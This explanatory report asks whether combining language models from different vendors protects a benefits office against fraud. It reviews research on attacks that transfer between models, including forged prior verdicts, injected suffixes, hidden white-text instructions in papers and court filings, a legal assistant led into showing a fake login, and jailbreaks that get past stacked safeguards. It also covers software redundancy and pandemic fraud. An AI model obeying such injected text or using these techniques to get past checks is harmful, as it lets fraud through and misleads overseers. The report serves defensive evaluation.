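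The two studies suggest that small rewordings transfer weakly between decision models and that false arguments transfer well. This does not prove that the models share a particular flaw, because most of the open models in Hu's study were less accurate than Jev even without an attack, and a persuasive falsehood might have fooled them without any tuning on Jev. The ring would benefit whether or not the models share a flaw.

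Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction in *Hidden Risks of Jev*. They searched for a suffix on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, without querying Jev, and then used it against Jev. The suffix produced the attacker's chosen answer 97 to 100 per cent of the time on three customer-service tasks. Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence here that an attack can transfer from one developer's model to another's. Liu and colleagues object that the suffix adds a new customer request and so changes the meaning of the message. If a message ends by asking to cancel a subscription, a model that reports a cancellation request has arguably read it correctly.

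The objection matters less for a claim file. If a claimant adds a false sentence about their income, the file supports a different decision. A caseworker who saw only the file might make the same mistake as the model, but the office would still have paid a false claim.

The three studies' results on ordinary injections also differ from those of Liu and colleagues. In Lan's tests, at least one of four fixed injections reversed Jev's answer on 46 per cent of questions. In Wang's, one injection never worked on the subscription task but succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time on ticket routing, so a model that resists an injection on one task may not resist it on another. Liu and colleagues attacked only confident decisions, mostly about a text's topic, and these may be harder to change than judgements about what a customer needs.

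### Phishing emails, the closest test to a false claim

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, compared the two kinds of task by sending the same attacks to Jev, five general language models from OpenAI and Z.ai, and small classifiers built for filtering. When the systems had to spot harmful requests, forged notes claiming that an earlier check had cleared the request did not get any harmful requests past Jev. When they had to spot phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, similar notes worked.

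In phishing detection, as in claims handling, no single feature is enough to decide a case. The judge has to weigh the sender, links and tone together, much as a claim reader weighs a payslip against a tenancy agreement. The table shows the results for 100 phishing emails when the researchers added two forged verdicts. The last column assumes that emails a judge missed before the attack would still get through.

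| Judge | Flagged without an attack | Share of flagged emails that then got past (per cent) | Total that would get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 62 | 29 | about 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64 | 33 | about 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 28 | about 56 |
| Three GLM models from Z.ai | 77–81 | 8–11 | about 25–32 |

For Jev and the two OpenAI models, ordinary misses account for about two-thirds of the emails that would get through. The office should therefore measure how many false claims a model approves without any attack before it worries about injections. The GLM models did better on both ordinary misses and injections. The general models changed their verdicts on 4 to 9 per cent of repeated, unaltered inputs, so part of the GLM rate may be due to chance.

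OpenAI's recent models were among the hardest to jailbreak, but the forged verdicts worked on them about three times as often as on Z.ai's open-weight GLM models. A government that chose its models by their resistance to jailbreaks could therefore pick the wrong ones for reading claims. If the office required unanimous approval and one of the GLM models was on the panel, at most about 32 of the 100 emails could get through.

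The most successful attack in the study was a sentence describing the email as a training example. It made Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, miss 62 per cent of the phishing it had flagged, but did not make Jev miss any additional emails. If an attacker used only that sentence, a panel that needed both models' approval would still stop the 62 emails that Jev flagged, but many of the other 38 would get through. An adaptive attacker could put the sentence and the forged verdicts in one email, and the panel's protection would then depend on whether they interfered with each other.

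### Attacks tailored to each model

If the office split its caseload, the ring could write a separate document for each vendor's model. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, tested how hard that would be by searching separately on seven decision models for text that produced each possible wrong answer. They succeeded on 32 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, and a successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 queries. In one example, they used a different sentence for each model to make all seven dismiss a leaked password-like credential as harmless test data. The study does not measure transfer. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a vendor.

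Accuracy was again a poor guide to resistance, as models with almost the same accuracy on the sampled tasks differed by about 20 percentage points in how often the attack worked. The success rate also depended on how the model was used. The attack on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna succeeded 88 per cent of the time through an interface that returns fixed decisions, 77 per cent through ordinary chat and 60 per cent when the model reasoned first. Two vendors could therefore sell the same model with quite different levels of protection.

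The search relied on the probabilities that each model returned, which a claimant would see only by buying access to the same model. The ring could also use a fixed sentence, which needs no search. Among fixed one-sentence attacks, a claim that someone had already made the decision worked up to 57 times as often as an explicit command. This is consistent with the phishing result, where a forged verdict worked but a field that only claimed authority mostly did not.

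Many offices would try to limit the damage by letting the model decide only when it is confident. In Hu's tests, Jev settled cases automatically when its confidence was at least 0.8 and passed the rest to a person. Under attack, 41 per cent of the cases it would otherwise have settled went to a person, and Jev decided 23.5 per cent of the rest wrongly, so about one attacked case in seven ended in a wrong decision that nobody reviewed. A ring that floods the office with doubtful claims also uses up caseworkers' time, because more cases are referred to them.

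### Models that grade and score

An agency might instead have a model score applications and act only on the highest or lowest scores. Developers already use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) tested how well attacks made for one judge worked on another. Attacks transferred between open models 51 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the type of attack, between frontier models 21 to 32 per cent of the time, and from open to frontier models 22 to 35 per cent of the time. Practising on an open model therefore helped attackers here, whereas in the Arena, attacks on Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

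These rates alone do not show how correlated the judges' failures were, because that also depends on how often attacks succeed on each judge in general. If a third of the attacks made for one judge also work on another, the correlation is strong when attacks on the second judge generally succeed only 5 per cent of the time, and zero when they generally succeed a third of the time.

Text can also win a high score without containing any attack that a reader would recognise. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model to write introductory instructions for other language models that would raise their answers' scores from a judge model, Command R+. Three judge models not used in the training also gave those answers the highest scores. A ring could similarly learn what kinds of supporting letters one model scores highly, then send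 such letters to an office that uses another.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attack methods on judge models and found no model family that resisted all of them. Fake reasoning supporting the wrong verdict was among the methods that worked consistently across tasks and models, which matches the results for false arguments on Jev.

Claims often include scans and photographs, and the evidence on whether image attacks transfer between models is mixed. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that images altered using an open Qwen model also raised the scores that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave. Lan and colleagues tuned images against three open decision models at once and found that the attacks transferred weakly to many others. The two studies measured different things, since a higher score need not change a decision.

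### Hidden instructions in research papers

People have already planted text for language models in real documents. The best-documented cases are research papers, whose authors hoped reviewers would paste them into a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists at least 15 such papers on a public preprint server. Most of the hidden instructions were simply to write a positive review, but those in three papers detailed what to praise. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the journal *Nature* reported submissions with white text on a white background, and the 2026 rules of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, class hidden instructions as research misconduct.

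Nobody has shown that the instructions in those papers changed a real review, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether they could. In a small trial, *Publish to Perish* (2025) added a typical hidden instruction to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o to review them. The model still listed weaknesses. Its reviews were positive with or without the instruction, so the trial could not show that the instruction worked. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) ran a larger test with real review data and concluded that simple injections carried a high risk of manipulation.

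### Attempts against courts

Two attempts against public bodies came to light in 2026, both in courts, and both failed. In Connecticut, a man representing himself put tiny white text in his filings, telling any AI model that read them to agree with him. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that the state's courts do not use AI to review filings. The judge had read a printed copy and denied the motion. He still punished the attempt and ordered the man to file on paper and in person from then on.

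In Brazil, two lawyers hid an instruction in a labour claim that told the court's AI to respond superficially and not to challenge the documents. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* reports that the court's system, Galileu, flagged the text before the model processed it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the other side never answered the claim, so the lawyers' client won by default without needing the trick. The court fined the lawyers 10 per cent of the award, about $16,000.

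A similar attack did work on a commercial product, though only in a test. In December 2025, security researchers at PromptArmor gave a document containing hidden text to the legal research assistant made by vLex, whose customers include governments. The assistant displayed a fake login screen that would have sent the user's password to the attacker. Mondaq reports that vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers disclosed it.

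The court cases are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because a successful one may never come to light. Both courts caught text that becomes obvious once someone prints the page or changes the colour of the type. Neither step would reveal a false argument in ordinary black type. Checking for hidden text is easy and would have stopped the Brazilian lawyers, but it would not stop the plausible arguments that transferred between decision models.

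This evidence supports GSA's advice that teams building on USAi should require meaningful human review before consequential decisions. Having people review only the cases where the model is unsure would fall short of that, because an attack can leave a model confident and wrong. Punishment offers less protection against a fraud ring that files claims under stolen identities than it did in the courts, where the culprits had signed their filings and could lose their licences.

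## Whether redundant components fail independently

A second vendor's model is worth paying for only if it catches false claims that the first one misses. Engineers have faced the same question with ordinary software. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification, every version runs on each input, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that they all fail on one input is the product of their failure rates, so a few ordinary programs could together be extremely reliable. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever they disagreed, much as the benefits office would send a claim to a caseworker if one model objected. Interest in the method has revived because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of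 a program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and checked the answers against another program that had already been through several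 million tests.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

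The programs from the two universities shared failures too. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Adding the Irvine program as a backup to the Virginia one would not have prevented any of these failures. The correlation between their failures was about 0.59, the highest value their unequal failure rates allow.

Redundancy still helped a good deal on average. The published counts imply that a program picked at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million, two programs both failed on about 13, and at least two out of three failed on about 37. A second program cut failures by a factor of about 54, and a majority vote of three cut them by a factor of 19. If the failures had been independent, the second program would have cut them by a factor of about 1,900.

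Knight and Leveson tested one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. They concluded only that the method may be less reliable than independence predicts, and advised against relying on it where lives are at stake until more evidence was available. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A benefits office is better placed to check this assumption, because its models will make mistakes often enough for staff to count how many they share.

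### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases in limited-precision arithmetic. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. The most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other students.

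Separately developed programs may fail together because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or because ordinary testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes a model by Eckhardt and Lee that makes the first explanation precise. In this model, two teams that never communicate still produce programs whose failures are positively correlated, because both programs receive the same inputs and some inputs are harder than others.

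The benefits office can be used to work through the reasoning. Let θ be the chance that a particular document beats a model, and let it vary from one document to the next. Suppose two models are equally strong and, for any given document, one model's failure has no bearing on the other's. The chance that a randomly chosen document beats both is then

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over documents and Var is the variance. The first term is the figure for independent failures. The second is positive whenever some documents are better than others.

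Suppose that nine in ten of the fraud ring's documents are crude and beat each model 5 per cent of the time, while the rest are clever and beat it 55 per cent of the time. The average is 10 per cent, as in the earlier examples. The chance that a document beats both models is the square of that average, 0.01, plus the variance, 0.0225. This comes to 3.25 per cent, or about once in 31 tries, instead of the once in 100 expected if the failures were independent. The correlation between the models' failures is 0.25, although neither model has influenced the other. If the ring learns to write only clever documents, about 30 per cent of them will beat both models, and it will need only three or four tries on average.

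The Arena's transfer matrix allowed the same explanation, that some attacks are simply stronger than others, even against models that share no particular flaw.

### Why many operating systems share few flaws

Research on operating systems is more encouraging. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) studied 11 server systems from the BSD, Solaris, Linux and Windows families. Using 2,270 security flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database had recorded for these systems between 1994 and 2011, they counted how many affected both systems in each of the 55 possible pairs.

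A service that runs on several machines can be built to keep working as long as an attacker controls only a minority of them. If every machine runs the same system, an attacker who finds one unknown flaw can use it on all of them with little further effort. If the systems share no flaws, the attacker needs a new one for each machine, and a vendor may fix the first before the attacker finds the last. *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (2025) estimates that, in one fully diversified design, an attacker with five working exploits would bring down the whole system only half the time.

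Garcia and colleagues found no shared flaws in 11 of the 55 pairs of operating systems, even with all the bundled software installed. The number rose to 21 when they counted only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network on a server stripped of its applications. Systems from the same family shared more flaws, and Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 had many in common because Windows 2003 reused much of the older system's code. Linux distributions shared fewer than the researchers expected, since each customises its core software. Similarly, attacks on language models carried over less between models built on different base models.

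Garcia and colleagues cite a less encouraging analysis by Rajnovic, which found that 21 per cent of 2,356 security notices from the US government's computer emergency team affected more than one vendor. They point out that those notices cover many kinds of product besides operating systems. Their own data include only flaws that somebody found and published. However, they treated every shared flaw as though one attack would work on both systems, when an attacker might need a separate one for each.

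Part of the contrast with Knight and Leveson comes from how the two studies counted failures. Knight and Leveson's 1,255 shared failures cover all 27 programs together, while Garcia and colleagues looked at pairs. In the programming experiment, 90 pairs combined a program from each university where both programs had failed at least once, and 54 of those pairs never failed on the same input. Most of the shared failures came from a minority of pairs. In both studies, a buyer could have found two components with no known failure in common, but only by testing them, because having different authors did not guarantee it.

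The rest of the contrast probably comes from what the components do. All 27 programs had to solve the same geometry problem, with the same hard parts for every programmer. A security flaw in an operating system usually lies in how one piece of code works, so two separately written systems need not share it. Judging a claim is more like the geometry problem, because each vendor's model has to decide whether the same payslip is genuine, and a well-made forgery is difficult for all of them. Vendors' models may therefore behave more like Knight and Leveson's programs than like unrelated operating systems, at least when the attack is a convincing falsehood rather than an exploit of one model's quirk.

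### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Knight and Leveson used random inputs, whereas a fraud ring chooses its inputs deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks, because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the owner is uncertain about the attacker. Some security specialists disagree, on the grounds that an attacker knows what he is doing. To the owner, though, the arrival of a new kind of successful attack is still a chance event. The odds change after the first success, since intruders may exploit a hole intensively until somebody closes it, just as the fraud ring would reuse a document that worked.

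Probabilities are easier to estimate for some attackers than for others. Littlewood and Strigini contrast vandalism by large crowds, which produces plenty of data, with a single attack by a hostile government, which produces almost none. Fraud against a benefits office is more like the vandalism, because staff can learn from thousands of past claims. Even rough probabilities can show that one design is better than another across a wide range of assumptions.

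A more practical objection is that an attacker who can defeat one system will have no trouble defeating a second copy of it. This is true of identical copies, including when an office buys the same developer's model from two vendors, but it does not settle what happens when the components differ. Littlewood and Strigini hold that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct", but they also reject independence as the goal. The best outcome is for each component to succeed wherever another fails.

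Designers can try to keep redundant components from failing together in three ways. Separation keeps the teams and their equipment apart so that mistakes do not spread between them, and at best it makes their failures independent. Forced diversity goes further by requiring the teams to use different methods, such as different algorithms for the same task. Tailored diversity means choosing each component to be strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. Buying models from several vendors is a form of separation, and a weak one when the vendors have trained their models on similar text.

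Forced diversity can do better than independence because the components may no longer find the same inputs difficult. If the chances that a document beats the two models are θ₁ and θ₂, the chance that it beats both becomes

E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]·E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

and the covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half the ring's documents rely on a forged number and half on a persuasive story. If one model accepts a fifth of the forged numbers and none of the stories, and the other does the reverse, each fails on 10 per cent of documents but no document beats both. The ring would have to put a successful forgery and a successful story in the same claim, and hope that neither spoiled the other.

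*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a framework that automatically generates several variants of one program, runs them all on each input and checks for differences in behaviour. Its designers construct the variants so that an input able to compromise one cannot compromise the others. Knight, who had shown that separate teams do not produce independent programs, helped develop the framework. The approach depends on knowing in advance what kinds of attack each variant resists, but a vendor cannot give an office a comparable list of the documents that would fool its model.

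### Seven safeguards and three questions

Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose joint-failure formula was used for the office's two models, applied these methods to language models in August 2026. They put seven safeguards around the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and repeated the work on a Llama 2 model of the same size.

Two of the safeguards were filters that looked for improbable or unusual text. One was a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify requests and answers as harmful or not. Two were probes, simple classifiers that read the target model's internal activity at different depths. Another was an instruction that encouraged the target to refuse. The last scrambled some characters in several copies of each prompt and took a majority vote over the resulting answers. Under the unanimous approval rule, a prompt had to get past all seven.

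Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated search for fluent jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests, three times against each safeguard and three times with none. The search used information about which safeguard was in place to adapt its attacks. They then considered the same three questions that arose for the office's two models.

**Can an attacker reach the same goals past each safeguard?** Here the attacker may write a new prompt for each safeguard. The correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620, so the figures for the safeguards are not strong evidence of common blind spots. The attack succeeded on 74 per cent of requests to the unprotected model, so a correlation of 0.620 means that two runs reached the same result on about 85 requests in 100, compared with 62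 if the runs had been unrelated.

No pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that level. Five of the 21 pairs lay above it, by at most 0.026, but the uncertainty in each pair's estimate was several times that amount. The safeguards agree mostly because some requests are much easier than others to get past Vicuna, whichever safeguard surrounds it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how readily the unprotected model answered each request, 71 per cent of the association between safeguards disappeared. This is the same effect as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The safeguards are still not independent, but the experiment does not show that they agree because they are similar.

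To test whether safeguards fail on the same prompts, the researchers sent 800 successful and unsuccessful attack prompts through each one. One filter and one probe blocked none of them, so they had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with having no safeguard. The filter blocked every prompt that carried a standard adversarial suffix but none of the fluent ones, so it added nothing against an attacker who uses fluent prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800.

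On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but made almost no difference to the outcome, because most of them would have failed anyway. A benefits office could similarly overestimate a second model that rejects many false claims, if the first model already rejects the same ones. Staff would need to count how many false claims the second model caught among those the first had approved.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combinations of safeguards and compared the results with a prediction based on attacking each safeguard separately. Under this prediction, a combination fails on a request only if every safeguard in it failed on that request when attacked alone.

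| Safeguards combined on Vicuna | Best single safeguard (attack success, per cent) | Predicted for the combination | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two text filters | 72 | 65 | 72 |
| The two probes | 73 | 67 | 75 |
| One probe and the refusal instruction | 73 | 67 | 76 |
| One text filter and the scrambling method | 65 | 59 | 66 |
| All except the guard model | 65 | 47 | 57 |
| All seven | 3 | 2 | 2 |

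None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Six safeguards together beat the best of them, but by less than half the predicted margin, and the full set of seven was not detectably better than the guard model. The researchers attribute the shortfall to interactions among the safeguards.

Chance may explain much of it for the pairs. An automated attack sometimes fails on a request by chance, and the prediction counts a request as safe if either of two separate runs failed. Applied to two runs against the unprotected model, each successful 74 per cent of the time, the same method would give a predicted success rate of about 67 per cent for a pair of safeguards that did nothing. That is close to the predictions for the first three pairs in the table.

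### One strong safeguard and its weak spot

The guard model provided nearly all the protection, but how well it worked depended on the attack. It let through 3 per cent of attempts from the first attack, an automated search. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which another language model read the target's replies and rewrote the request. The second attack used about a thirtieth of the search effort and did worse than the first against the other six safeguards, but it got past the guard model 19 per cent of the time. The first attack surrounded a request with other text that the guard recognised as suspicious, while the second reworded the request until it looked harmless.

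An office that tested its strongest model against only one kind of fraud could make the same error. The researchers conclude that a diversity figure describes a particular combination of safeguards, attacker and target, and means little unless all three are specified.

The full stack also refused more harmless prompts than tests of the individual safeguards suggested. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone. If the safeguards had refused prompts independently, the figure would have been 81, so their mistakes overlapped. But the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts designed to look suspicious, it refused 398. Two of the safeguards change what the target model writes, and together they produced refusals that neither caused by itself.

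### What carries over to models from different vendors

The study covers single jailbreak prompts against two small models from 2023, and it does not test prompt injection. One automated judge labelled most of the answers. A person relabelled about a quarter of the answers to the automated search, which changed about 9 per cent of all the labels for that search and left the main result the same. On Llama 2 the attack succeeded so rarely that the comparison between safeguards was uninformative, with three estimates of the agreement between unprotected runs ranging from 0.171 to 0.504. The method works only where safeguards fail fairly often, so it would be least informative about the strongest current models.

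The larger difference is that all seven safeguards surrounded one model. An attacker who got past them still had to persuade Vicuna to answer, so Vicuna's own weak points affected every result. With two vendors' models there is no common target, and one may have learned to refuse a request that the other answers readily. The agreement of 0.620 therefore doesn't estimate ρ for models from different vendors. The poems suggested a much lower figure for jailbreaks, and the tests of model judges suggested one nearly as high as 0.620 for judgements about text.

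The extra false refusals probably do not carry over either. Models from different vendors cannot alter each other's answers if they read the same claim without seeing each other's work. The office could test each model alone and add up the false objections, and the total should be about right if every test used the same honest claims.

The guard model was the experiment's closest equivalent to a second vendor's model, since it was a separate network that processed the text itself. Its failures had a correlation of at most 0.110 with those of any other safeguard. That correlation is low mostly because the guard model seldom failed, so it is little evidence of whether the model processed the text differently. Adding six weaker safeguards to it did not measurably improve protection, and raised false refusals from 26 to 83 per cent.

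The three questions and the test with no safeguard still apply here. Before an office compares two vendors' models, it could attack one of them twice in the same way and see how much the two runs agree. If the two vendors' models agree with each other at least as much as one model agrees with itself, the second vendor has added little. The office would then have to attack the two models together, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found no way to work out the combined result from separate tests.

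### Which detectors are worth combining

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has compared combinations of models from different developers. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) asked language models to decide whether a message to a public-service chatbot was an attack. The test set had 770 harmless messages from real use of government chatbots and 159 attacks generated by an automated system. The judges were two models from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic.

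The researchers combined the judges' scores with weights that they tuned on four-fifths of the messages and tested on the rest. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms.

| Number of judges | Best combination | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1 | 0.880 |
| 2 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | 0.896 |
| 3 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 |
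| 4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 |

The choice of judges mattered more than the number. Only four of the ten possible pairs beat their better member, and only two of the ten trios beat the best pair within them. All five groups of four did worse than the best trio they contained. Both judges in the best pair came from the same developer. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest score of the five on its own, slightly improved the OpenAI pair, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash made it worse.

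These differences are small. The best three judges together make roughly seven fewer mistakes in 929 messages than one judge, so chance could account for much of the ordering. Some of the decline in larger groups may come from tuning several weights on so few attacks. Le and colleagues also did not adapt the attacks to the combined detectors, so their results show how judges fail on the same messages, not what a determined attacker could achieve against the panel.

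If the office combines the models' scores into a weighted total, confident approvals from some models can outweigh another's objection, so adding a model can make the panel worse at stopping attacks. If the office requires unanimous approval, an extra model that works separately can never let through a document that the others would have stopped, though it can add false objections. GPT-5.1 raised very few false alarms but missed about 21 per cent of the attacks. Gemini 3 Flash missed only 8 per cent, but about a fifth of the messages it flagged were false alarms. Gemini's lower miss rate could make it worth adding under a rule of unanimous approval, if the office has enough caseworkers to deal with the false alarms.

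GovTech's public-service chatbots use one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, instead of a panel. It answers in about a second and a half. Le and colleagues recommend using the two OpenAI models together only for labelling data offline, where speed matters less.

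## Fraud against separate state benefit systems in the US pandemic programmes

Unlike the experiments on redundant software, American unemployment insurance during the pandemic faced many criminals trying to get paid. The federal government sets common rules for the scheme, but 53 agencies run it, one for each state plus the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Each agency applies its own laws on its own computer system. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025) reports that, according to officials, Iowa had to modify a mainframe to handle the pandemic programmes, while Connecticut and California were moving to new systems. Fraudsters still took money from many of these agencies by the same method, claiming benefits in other people's names.

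In March 2020 Congress added three temporary programmes to ordinary unemployment insurance. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) paid people not covered by the ordinary scheme, such as independent contractors. A second programme added $600 a week to benefits until the end of July 2020, and a third extended benefits for people who had used theirs up. By January 2023 the agencies had paid out about $888 billion. The caseload was in effect split among separate systems, but claimants chose which system handled their claim, and little stopped a fraudster from filing in several.

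### Potential and proven fraud

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated unemployment fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of all benefits from April 2020 to May 2023. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* bases this range on statistical sampling and a method of filling gaps in the data. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Department of Labor replied that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", though it did not dispute that fraud was rampant at the start. In an earlier report, also called *Unemployment Insurance*, GAO had estimated more than $60 billion by applying the low end of the department's fraud rate for ordinary insurance, and had urged caution about the result. The Inspector General's larger figure of at least $191 billion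 covers all improper payments, including honest mistakes and missing paperwork.

Proven fraud is far smaller than GAO's estimate. By May 2023 the states had recovered about $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, roughly 1 per cent of that estimate. The Inspector General's investigations had led to just over 1,200 indictments or initial charges by January 2023.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Potentially Fraudulent Unemployment Insurance Payments in High-Risk Areas Increased to $45.6 Billion* (2022) compared the states' records and found 991,793 Social Security numbers that had been used to collect benefits in two or more states. States paid $28.97 billion on claims under those numbers between March 2020 and April 2022, or about $29,000 per number. Claims that used the numbers of dead people or federal prisoners, or that came from suspicious email accounts, brought the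 total of potentially fraudulent payments to $45.6 billion.

The Inspector General calls these payments potentially fraudulent. Some of the million or so Social Security numbers belong to victims of identity theft, and others to people who claimed in several states under their own names. Some of the payments may not involve fraud, because the rule barred only claims in two states for the same week, so a person could have lawfully claimed in one state and later in another.

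The 2025 audit checked how many such suspicions the states had confirmed. It covered 181 claimants in ten states who had received $1.63 million. The states confirmed fraud by 46 claimants, worth $404,288, or 25 per cent of the money. They attributed only six of the 46 cases to filing in several states, and the rest to other reasons, including identity fraud and bank account fraud. The confirmed share ranged from nine of 11 claimants in Florida to eight of 72 in California and none of 30 in Iowa, the District of Columbia and the Virgin Islands.

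Some of that variation reflects how hard each state looked for fraud. The auditors did not verify the states' findings, and four of the ten states did not record a payment to an impostor as an overpayment until an investigation had identified the impostor. California reported no fraud in the weekly federal supplement for ten consecutive quarters. The 25 per cent figure therefore cannot be applied to the $29 billion, and it may well be too low even for the claimants in the sample. The Dallas Express reports a similar audit of claims under dead people's Social Security numbers, in which states confirmed 52 per cent of the money as fraudulent.

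### How one method worked in many states

*COVID-19* (2022), by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, examined 214 paid cases drawn at random from California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan. It classed 25 of the claimants as likely fraudsters, meaning that the records supported the suspicion but no court had convicted them. Those 25 were linked to 603 claims in 24 states, 13 of which paid. On average, 60.5 per cent of their claims succeeded. The rate for fraudsters in general must be lower, because the sample included only people whom a state had paid at least once.

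The method's success varied by state, and 11 of the 24 states paid nothing on these claims. With nine apparent cases of identity theft included, the payments came to $7.1 million, of which California paid 92 per cent. One claimant had links to 235 other claims in three states. California paid 87 of them, worth $1.57 million, and the other two states paid none. The auditors did not publish how many claims each state received, so part of California's share may reflect where the fraudsters filed. But a ring did not need a method that worked in every state, because it could try several states and send more claims to those that paid.

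A typical fraud began with a real person's Social Security number, which the ring used to file a PUA claim. For the programme's first nine months, claimants only had to state that they were eligible, without proving their earnings. Agencies were supposed to verify claimants' identities, but the four states did not do this adequately and could not verify 23 of the 214 sampled claimants. Of the agencies that answered the auditors' survey, 54 per cent had suspended some payment controls to pay people faster, and 77 per cent had reassigned staff who normally look for overpayments to processing payments. Agencies were dealing with more than 101 million new claims in a year, compared with 11 million in 2019.

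Different software could not have helped at any of these steps. An agency's program could work perfectly and still pay the ring, because its rule was to accept the claimant's statement without proof. A vote among Knight and Leveson's programs could correct some mistakes in following a sound specification, but if the specification requires accepting an unsupported statement, every correct program will accept it. The stolen number was also equally convincing in every state, because it was genuine.

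Even within one state, details repeated across claims did not always stop a ring. The claimant with 235 linked claims gave the address of a three-bedroom house that 90 other claims also used, and an email address that 145 others used. California stopped paying 164 days after the first payment. Another claimant filed 48 claims from one address and collected on 21. Each claim might have looked ordinary on its own, and only someone who compared them could see the repetition.

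### Which states and controls did better

The same four states ran both programmes at the same time, and the auditors found likely fraud in 22 of 98 PUA cases but only three of 116 ordinary claims. Ordinary insurance required a history of work and earnings, while PUA initially relied on claimants' own statements. The rate for ordinary claims, 2.6 per cent, is close to the 2.8 per cent of payments that the Labor Department had estimated as fraud in those states before the pandemic. The surge in claims hit both programmes, so it does not explain the losses by itself. The comparison is imperfect because the programmes served different people and three cases are few, but a gap of almost nine to one is too wide for chance to explain.

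The four states also differed from one another.

| State | Estimated fraud, March–September 2020 (per cent of payments) | PUA claimants paid on time, to March 2021 (per cent) | Compared claims with other states early in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 19.2 | 88 | No |
| Georgia | 7.8 | 83 | No |
| Michigan | 3.9 | 84 | Yes |
| Kentucky | 2.2 | 75 | No |

Michigan was the only one of the four states to use both a cross-match of interstate claims and a new identity-checking service, yet Kentucky did better without either. The fraud rates for the three states with smaller losses are based on a few cases each, so their order could easily be due to chance. The auditors chose the four states partly because of suspicions about them and did not extrapolate the results to the whole country.

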